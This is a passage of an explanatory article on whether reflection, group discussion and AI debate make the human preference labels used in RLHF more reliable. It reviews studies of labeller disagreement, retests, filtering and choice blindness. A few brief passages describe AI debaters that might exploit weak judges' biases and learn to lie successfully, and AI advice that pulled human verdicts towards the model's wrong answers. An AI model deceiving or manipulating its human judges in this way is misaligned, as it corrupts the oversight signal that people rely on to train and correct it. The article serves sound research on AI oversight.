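# Can deliberation and debate improve the human feedback labels used to train AI?

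## What is a human feedback label, and what would count as improving it?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label, and the person who gives it is a labeller (many papers say annotator or rater). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what these labels favour. Labellers get tired, lack facts, fall for the same tricks of style and hold different values, and all of this affects the labels used in training. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether labels would be more reliable if people first thought for longer, discussed the choice with others, or heard AI systems argue about it.

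### From the labeller's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she takes lisinopril for her blood pressure and has a sore back, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The model produces two answers. Answer A says in two sentences that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, so she should ask a pharmacist first. Answer B is five polished paragraphs long, gives a dose and a list of warning signs, and falsely states that the two drugs do not affect each other. The human feedback label is the choice a labeller makes when shown both answers side by side and told to click the more helpful one.

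Human feedback labels are older than chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an AI system doing a task. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie, or reported that they could not compare the two. The researchers recorded a tie as an even split between the two clips and left out the pairs that people could not compare.

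A single click says little, so developers collect many of them and fit a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The standard link between the numbers and the clicks is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a labeller picks answer A over answer B, rA and rB are the scores the reward model gives the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. P depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 95% when A is three points ahead. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an older form, in which each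 item has a positive strength p and A wins with probability pA / (pA + pB). Substituting exp(r) for each p and dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the formula above.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller picks A and 1.31 when the labeller picks B, and the larger penalty shifts the scores more. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Labellers don't need to look at these answers, so a habit in their labels spreads to questions they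 never saw.

The formula has no term for why a labeller chose an answer. If 75 of 100 labellers pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(75/25), or about 1.1 points for A. If 70 pick B, the gap is about 0.85 points for B, and training pushes the model towards B, the answer with the false sentence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind the procedure: each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when people differ. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference datasets hold either one labeller's choice per item or a single merged label, so it is often impossible to see how labellers split.

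### Why labellers split on the same pair

Suppose 100 labellers see the ibuprofen pair and 60 pick B. Some of the 60 skimmed or misclicked, and would pick A if asked again. This is random error, and it averages out over repeated or additional votes. If each labeller independently picks the right answer 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

Other labellers picked B because it is long and sounds confident. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both habits among the common faults in preference data, where longer answers look more helpful and fluent wrong answers beat plain right ones. A mistake that many labellers share is a systematic error. Extra votes do not remove it and can make the majority more likely to be wrong. When each labeller is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a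 majority of eleven only 25%.

Other labellers read both answers carefully but don't know how the two drugs interact. One sentence from a pharmacist would change their label. When everybody lacks the same fact, the tally looks the same as it would under systematic error, and collecting more votes is just as useless. But people who lack information use the fact when they get it, whereas someone swayed by five polished paragraphs may read the pharmacist's sentence and still prefer B. Missing information matters more as models take on work that few people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about handing safety research over to AI systems, describes the extreme case, in which "human approval does not indicate correctness" on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

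If the false sentence is removed from answer B, both answers are accurate, but labellers will probably still disagree. One might think a chatbot should send the patient to a pharmacist, while another thinks an adult is entitled to know the dose and the warning signs and can decide for herself. If they have the same facts and have heard each other's reasons but still disagree, they have a stable disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a likely example from safety testing of AI in mental health, where experts gave different ratings because they worked from different frameworks and norms. In such cases, a majority vote mostly records which view was more common among the people the developer hired.

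Labellers who seem to disagree about values may only be interpreting the instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Their labels will conflict even if they would agree about every answer once told which sense to use. A better instruction would resolve this kind of disagreement.

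### Three ways to intervene before the click

In reflection, one person reconsiders a judgement alone, given more time, questions to work through, or a request to write down reasons. In deliberation, several people exchange reasons in a structured way, and each then gives or revises a judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them.

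With the ibuprofen pair, reflection gives the hurried labeller a chance to notice that answer B makes a claim worth checking, but it doesn't provide the pharmacology needed to check it. Deliberation can, if someone in the group knows the pharmacology and the others believe them. In a debate, the system arguing for A has a strong incentive to point out the false sentence, and the system arguing for B has an incentive to defend it. Discussion may reveal the disagreement over whether to send the patient to a pharmacist without resolving it.

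### Where the question comes from

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that finding out whether such methods work requires experiments on people. They reasoned that if people answered every question about their values reliably, the only remaining uncertainty would be about machine learning. But direct answers mostly reflect quick intuition and its biases. Some questions require knowledge the person lacks, or more reasoning than anyone can do in the time available. The correct answers to others depend on a community's customs. Asking "Do you prefer A or B?" might therefore yield worse data than asking the same question "in light of argument S".

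Irving and Askell wanted to reach the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubted that the idea is well defined for real humans, and they expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing even after such reflection. AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge.

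The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has since broken the question into research problems in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which credits Irving and Askell with the initial thinking. The agenda asks whether alignment improves when people can discuss their preferences before they assign a rating. It also asks whether more time to reflect helps or hurts, given that slower labellers produce fewer labels. Other items concern pooling votes weighted by confidence, and having one copy of a strong model point out the flaws in another copy's argument. The agenda assumes that every output has a true quality that someone could in principle know. This assumption fits the false sentence in answer B much better than it fits the argument about pharmacists.

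*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, lists contested values as a separate bottleneck in human supervision. The other four bottlenecks are judgement that is biased and shifts with context, scarce attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and answers that only an expert can verify.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, the areas where a program can check the least. They concede, though, that human labels may not matter for much longer, because developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check or on feedback from other models.

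### Why agreement is not enough

Labellers may well agree more after deliberation, but more agreement doesn't always mean more accurate labels. Agreement is a tempting score because it is easy to measure and needs no answer key, but people also agree because they defer to a confident colleague or want to finish. For example, three labellers who are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, would be unanimous on 28% of two-way choices, and their majority would be right on 65%. If they talked first and two of them copied whoever spoke first, they would be unanimous on every choice, but their accuracy would drop to 60%.

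Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found something similar with AI advice in place of the confident colleague. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and used the most common answer among three raters as the group's verdict. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right, because the verdicts moved towards the model's answers in both cases. A different form of assistance raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount on items that its own model got wrong. The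 records do not establish that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to conditions at random, so assistance may not be the whole cause of these differences.

### Tests of a better label

The most direct test of a label is its accuracy against a known answer. But debate is meant for questions without an answer key, because a developer who had the key would train on it directly. Irving and Askell recognized this problem and proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, and where the wrong answer sounds plausible. Any success would then have to carry over to questions that nobody can check, and they listed the transfer of judging skill between domains as an open problem.

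When there is no answer key, an experimenter can show the same labeller the same item again later. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Labels like these carry no information about anybody's values. Retesting reveals random error and cases where the labeller has no opinion, but it doesn't detect consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer answer or always misreading "helpful" in the same way.

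When a labeller changes her mind after a discussion or debate, it also matters whether the change lasts. Psychologists have long found that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent, and an hour of discussion makes some very prominent. If she returns to her first choice when asked alone a week later, she was probably being polite or caught up in the moment. If she keeps the new choice, it is more likely that a reason persuaded her, though a well-told falsehood can also have a lasting effect.

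Comparing the answers of groups that never met reveals conformity that can't be seen within a single group. The three labellers who copy the first speaker are always unanimous, but two such groups reach the same answer only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Groups that follow the evidence should agree with each other more often. The comparison fails when all the labellers start with the same bias, because ten separate groups can all wrongly prefer the five polished paragraphs.

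Finally, an experimenter can count how often arguments move people towards the truth and how often away from it. The net effect on accuracy depends on both rates and on how many labellers were right to begin with. Suppose that, after hearing the arguments, half of the labellers who began with the wrong answer switch to the right one, and a quarter of those who began with the right answer switch to the wrong one. If 40 of 100 labellers start out right, 60 end up right, but if 80 start out right, only 70 do. The arguments lower accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of labellers start out right, even though labellers who start out wrong are twice as likely to switch.

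These rates may change when the arguments come from AI systems trained to win, because such systems can adapt to the judge. Irving and Askell had the intuition that debate would then correct the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability, while debaters would exploit the biases of judges below it. They also warned that honesty might win in an experiment with unpractised debaters even if debaters with more practice would learn to lie successfully.

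## Why do labellers disagree with each other and with themselves?

Labellers disagreed about which answer was better on between a quarter and two-fifths of the pairs in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels in both datasets, which the developers had released only in merged form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's scores for the two answers is treated as that person's preference.

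Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers diverging if labellers favoured different ones and at least one labeller had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2 24% do. Labellers had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. These shares depend partly on how many people label each pair, since each extra labeller adds another chance of disagreement. Measuring how often two labellers agree avoids that problem but has others.

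### What an agreement figure corrects for

The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which two labellers give the same answer. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% among human labellers on a sample of 300 preference pairs. But two people who click at random between two answers also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement, and pe is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If both labellers pick the left-hand answer half the time, pe is 50%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. If both pick it 80% of the time, pe rises to 68%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered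 preferences, two labellers agreed on 97.75% of judgements, but kappa was −0.010 because both gave the same answer nearly every time and would have matched on 97.77% by chance.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. On this measure, Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

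Published datasets can show much higher agreement because their developers have already removed much of the disagreement. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings. The developers then kept only the three most similar of up to five ratings and dropped labellers who consistently disagreed with the rest, which raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping items whose ratings were still far apart raised it to 0.791. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a successor dataset, reports kappas above 0.8 and attributes them to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying labels and high-disagreement items. A kappa calculated after such filtering can't be used to work out how often labellers originally disagreed.

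### What labellers disagree about

To find out why labellers disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons into ten categories, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Many pairs fit several categories, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100% and there are no totals for the classes.

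| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
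| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A task is underspecified when the user's request has more than one valid reading. When a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt. Verbosity is the largest category. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Labellers disagree about refusals because they differ on what a chatbot should help with. When a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer objected that there are none and the other listed some. In the errors category, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, and one answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes,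 which finds prime numbers. Some labellers miss mistakes like this, and others notice them but don't mind much.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste causes most disagreements and labelling mistakes cause few, because factors such as verbosity, complexity and ambiguous requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Their method can't fully support this conclusion. The coders used existing data and had to infer each cause from the text of the answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a coder can find a plausible reason for a disagreement that a misclick caused. The coders also agreed only moderately about the full set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, and in samples this small a share of 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The taxonomy covers only pairs on which labellers disagreed, so it misses the errors they share.

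Better evidence that some disagreement is more than noise comes from studying who disagrees. *PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen because they divide opinion. The labellers' education and past experience of toxic content, in combination with the prompt's topic, helped to explain their ratings, which would not be the case if the disagreement were only misclicks.

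### The same dataset labelled again

If something in a pair of answers makes labellers disagree, they should disagree again when the researcher asks in a different way. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They recruited 33 graduate students of computer science, trained them for an hour, and deliberately left "quality" undefined. Each student rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the answers in each pair. Two students labelled each item in both formats.

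Dsouza and Kovatchev found little difference in reliability between single ratings and choices between pairs, which developers usually collect because they assume choices are more reliable. Two students had the same preference 59% of the time when they chose directly (weighted kappa 0.40) and 54% when the researchers derived the preference from their ratings (0.38). But the highly disputed items were mostly different in the two formats. Their overlap was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no items in common and 1 means the same items.

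The students also contradicted themselves. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed when using the same format. Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.50 for the same student, somewhat higher than for different students. Some mismatches come from the scale, because a student who rates both answers 4 may still prefer one when forced to compare them.

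The labels also depended on the labeller. Labels from different language models agreed with each other more than labels from different students did, which Dsouza and Kovatchev think may be a sign of bias and a lack of diversity. The models' labels matched people's moderately well on which answer was better, but poorly on how much better.

The finding on formats may not hold for every kind of judgement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts on aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored one at a time.

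### How often people repeat their own choice

Retests of preference labels are rare. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them, had ten participants return after three days and repeat a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons, that gap could be chance.

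If we ignore ties, people who pick their usual favourite four times out of five would be expected to agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes who wavered this much would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between labellers could therefore come from each labeller's own inconsistency. The sample is too small to determine how much, because even if the 75 comparisons are independent, the true rate of self-agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

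People are more consistent with themselves on narrower questions. Asking how similar two answers are leaves less room for a change of mind than asking which one they would rather receive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, and no repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people who graded the same AI answers twice gave the same grade 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

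### Labels with no preference behind them

Some labellers answer inconsistently because they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many survey respondents gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, and from measurement artifacts, which come from confusion about the task. Their fourth type is genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay and a change of wording.

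Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling these apart by asking the same person again under changed conditions. Repeating an item later exposes non-attitudes, rewording it without changing its meaning exposes constructed preferences, and reversing the order of two answers exposes careless labelling. Comparing a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value shows whether she has a settled position on it. In the first three tests, a labeller's score is the share of repeats on which her answer stays the same, or moves by no more than about 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a two-way choice, a score near 50% suggests guessing.

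In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artifacts and 1 to a real but unsettled view. One labeller gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether burying a geocache is allowed. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The sorting also relied partly on the type of content, which helps explain why every inconsistent rating of a greeting was classed as a non-attitude.

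The rewording test used the three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that ask for the same thing in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One labeller rated one version of a request to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0.

### Do filters remove noise or dissent?

Developers could discard the labels of inconsistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. Both figures overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the labellers, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five labellers per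 prompt and took the majority. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everybody, flipped the majority for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

This analysis also measured inconsistency without having labellers rate the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each labeller's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to the labeller's ratings. By this measure, someone who gives every privacy request a 90 counts as consistent. A labeller who considers most privacy requests harmless and a few dangerous counts as inconsistent, because her ratings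 vary widely within the theme, even if she would give every request the same rating again tomorrow.

Labellers with high ratios were also more permissive (inconsistency and mean harm rating had a correlation of −0.65), so filtering them out makes the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that the noise is biased in one direction. But the same correlation would appear if permissive people drew more distinctions, and in that case the filter removes dissent. Demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter does not target one social group. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the filter produces a better reward model.

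Filters that compare labellers with each other are riskier still. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on two datasets that still contained spammers the original researchers had caught with separate quality checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their work. One filter scored people by their average kappa with everyone else, and the other two estimated reliability in more elaborate ways. The filters did best when they removed very few people. Once they removed more than about 5% of labellers, all three moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine labellers. On the crowdworker survey, no filter sorted spammers from genuine workers more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

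Filters meant to remove spammers tend to assume that they answer at random. Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the few who stood out chose the same option repeatedly. If that option is popular, a filter based on agreement scores the spammer well and removes a careful labeller with an unusual view. HelpSteer2's developers ran the same risk when they dropped labellers for disagreeing with the rest.

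Repeated items are safer because they compare a labeller only with herself, so a dissenter who gives the same unusual answer twice passes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone who is guessing but not to rank careful people. With 20 repeats, a score of 80% could be nearly 20 points off. The test also lowers the scores of people who are honestly torn between answers.

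### Reasons for choices people never made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method from psychology to test whether written justifications offer another way to check that labellers meant their choices. In the original experiments, participants chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

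Wu recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. On half of the trials, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why the participant had picked it. On four of these trials per person, 200 in all, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out the swap on 9.0% of the swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never did. One participant had picked an explanation of the name "morning star" that connected Lucifer with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

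More people probably noticed the swaps than the 9.0% suggests. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's written justification said outright that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. Complaints about the answer's quality did not count. Including the questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some justifications described the answer the person had actually picked. Participants also could not look at the two answers side by side again, so the experiment tested memory as well as preference. Many of the pairs may have been close calls, since participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

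The experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence for a label, because the justifications people wrote for choices they had never made were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write. It does not show that their original choices were arbitrary.

### What could fix each kind of disagreement

The table sorts the sources of disagreement by what could in principle resolve each.

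| Source of disagreement | Example | Possible remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and wavering | A labeller misclicks, or reverses a "slightly better" after three days | More votes | The errors have no common direction and average out |
| Non-attitudes | 89 and 15 for the same accurate answer | Nothing | There is no preference to recover, so the developer can only drop the label |
| Constructed preferences | 100 and 0 for one request in two wordings | Clearer instructions | Labellers need to know which consideration comes first |
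| Different senses of "helpful" | One labeller wants information, another emotional support | Clearer instructions | The labellers may agree once they answer the same question |
| Ambiguous request | The PostgreSQL server | More context | The user's purpose decides which reading is right |
| Missed errors | The Sieve of Eratosthenes | More context, or discussion | A reference answer exposes the error, as can a labeller who has spotted it |
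| Taste in length and format | 356 words or 53 | Nothing for users in general; more context for a particular user | People want different things, but one user's wishes can settle the choice for her |
| Views on when to refuse | Physical discipline of pets | Discussion for misunderstandings; nothing for differences of value | A written rule can settle the label while people go on disagreeing |

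## Which disputed labels get settled when labellers discuss them?

In principle, discussion can settle a dispute caused by a missed error but not one caused by a difference in taste. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) examines which disputes discussion can settle. The researchers recruited 316 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label short texts, discuss the ones they disagreed about, and label those again.

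### Sarcasm, places and a third answer

In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. Five earlier labellers had split three to two on each of the 40 reviews. In the relation task, workers decided whether a sentence expressed a link between a person and a place, such as Pavarotti having died in Modena. Official guidelines define what counts as living or dying somewhere, and 25 of the 40 sentences had a known answer.

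The experiment ran in four stages, an hour apart. Each worker first labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and stated how confident they were. The software then formed groups of three in which exactly one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed text in a chat window, under pseudonyms, and returned for a second round. Each worker then privately chose one of the two original labels or "irresolvable", and picked reasons for the disagreement from a list. In the last stage, the workers saw each other's final answers.

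A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group ended up choosing the same label from the original two. Workers who still disagreed could mark a dispute "irresolvable", but the pay may have encouraged them to agree anyway. The researchers offered 50 cents extra for each disputed text on which the whole group gave the expert answer, so a single dissenter could cost everybody the bonus.

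Many workers left between stages. The researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups, and 102 of the remaining 308 had lost a member, leaving one person against another.

### How many disputes ended in agreement

Schaekermann and colleagues do not report what share of disputes labellers resolved in each task, but they do report a test of how often groups that began split two against one ended up with the majority's label. If they used the standard test for a single proportion, the published result fits either 63 or 73 of 136 groups ending up with that label, so at least 46% of these groups reached agreement.

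They interpret the nearly even split as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This doesn't follow, because the groups that did not adopt the majority's label include groups that never agreed as well as groups that the dissenter won over. If dissenters rarely won, the same split could reflect a lot of pressure to conform.

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) later re-analysed the published data in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* and found that workers reversed 11.4% of sarcasm labels and 7.6% of relation labels, and changed another 3.0% and 3.2%, respectively, to "irresolvable". These rates are low partly because they include texts that nobody needed to discuss. Still, workers were no more likely to keep their labels in the subjective task, sarcasm, and they called disputes irresolvable about equally often in both tasks.

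### The reasons that predicted agreement

To find out what predicted agreement, Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the ten most disputed texts in each task. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of agreement (the probability that a group agreed divided by the probability that it didn't). A second regression covered only resolved disputes with a known answer, and estimated the odds that the group had agreed on the correct label. The table shows the regression coefficients converted into odds. A dash means the researchers' selection procedure left the factor out.

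| Factor | Odds of agreeing on a label | Odds that the agreed label was correct |
|---|---|---|
| All members call the case subjective, compared with none | 8.7 times lower | – |
| All blame contradictory evidence | 4.4 times lower | – |
| All blame a fuzzy definition | 4.3 times lower | – |
| All blame missing context | – | 18 times higher |
| All say the case needs expertise | – | 49 times lower |
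| Two against one, compared with one against one | 2.0 times lower | – |
| Members write equal amounts, compared with one doing all the writing | 4.4 times lower | 31 times lower |

For example, if a group has a 50% chance of agreeing when nobody calls the case subjective, its chance falls to about 10% when everybody does. The estimates in the right-hand column are much less certain than those in the left. For missing context, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of about 300.

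Whether a dispute was settled depended less on the type of task than on the reasons people gave. Sarcasm disputes were slightly more likely to end in agreement than relation disputes, but the difference could be due to chance. Even though judging sarcasm is subjective, some workers had missed the joke. One admitted, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke". In the relation task, workers said they settled disputes by going back to the definition or pointing to something in the sentence that others had overlooked.

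Missing context may have helped groups reach the correct label because the guidelines told workers to rely on the sentence and not to guess. In the re-analysis by Khadar and colleagues, about three-quarters of the labels that could be checked were for sentences that did not express the relation, so a group that noticed a missing fact would usually be right to answer "not expressed". But when a group thought it needed an expert, its members could still persuade each other to choose a wrong answer.

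Workers gave these reasons after two rounds of discussion, at the same time as their final labels, so the reasons are a poor guide to which items are worth discussing. People who have just failed to persuade each other have an obvious motive to call the case subjective. Workers were also not good at predicting disagreement beforehand. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, they scored 61% in the relation task and did no better than chance in the sarcasm task.

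Schaekermann and colleagues were surprised that groups did worse when everyone contributed equally. One possible explanation is that a decisive argument ends a discussion quickly, so the person who makes it writes most of the words. If so, silencing the other members would not help.

### Did the labels become more accurate?

Only the relation task had known answers. Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a worker's "expressed" labels that are right with the share of truly expressed relations that the worker found. They also randomly assigned 24 people to reconsider their labels alone, and 26 to reconsider after seeing who agreed and disagreed with them, but without discussion. Workers who discussed the sentences scored significantly higher than both groups and higher than the original labels. The other two groups did not detectably improve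 on the original labels, though a small improvement would have been easy to miss with so few people.

The paper shows the F1 scores only in a chart, and the researchers left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable". Leaving these out can raise the score even if no one finds a right answer, because workers who would have been wrong may choose "irresolvable" instead. In the re-analysis by Khadar and colleagues, which covered 1,003 labels on 21 sentences, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. That increase understates the effect of discussion, since some of those labels were never discussed. The two analyses suggest that discussion made the labels more accurate but do not establish by how much.

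### Exchanging arguments in writing

Two years earlier, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had tested a cheaper method in which workers never met. A worker answered a question and wrote a justification. If someone else had argued for the opposite answer, the worker read that argument and could switch. The questions asked whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. One sentence mentioned Bush and "his secretary of state" in a passage about the United States. Under the guidelines, workers could infer that national officials have lived in the country they serve, so the correct answer is yes.

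Drapeau and colleagues found that accuracy was 59% among 51 workers who only answered. Among 116 workers who also justified their answers and read a counter-argument, it was 66% before they reconsidered and 71% afterwards, so 7 points of the 12-point difference were present before anyone reconsidered. The researchers think that writing a justification helped, but they could not rule out that careless workers had dropped out of the longer task. The counter-arguments also came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, who could only be identified with an answer key.

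Reading a single opposing argument did not reliably lead workers to the right answer. In an early prototype, good arguments led some workers to correct a wrong answer, but bad arguments led almost as many to abandon a right one. In another experiment, the researchers wrote some of the counter-arguments. Workers who read these changed their answer 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were not clearly more likely to be correct. Accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with other workers' arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

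Drapeau and colleagues got better results by selecting workers who wrote more complex justifications, as measured by a standard readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they reconsidered. With this filter, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% to 64% for voting on the same budget.

The correct answer to all 20 test sentences was yes, so the experiment can't show whether workers' judgement improved or they just became more willing to say yes. An argument that made them more willing to infer that somebody had lived somewhere would raise their score, even if it also led them to say yes to sentences where the correct answer was no.

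### Arguing back and forth

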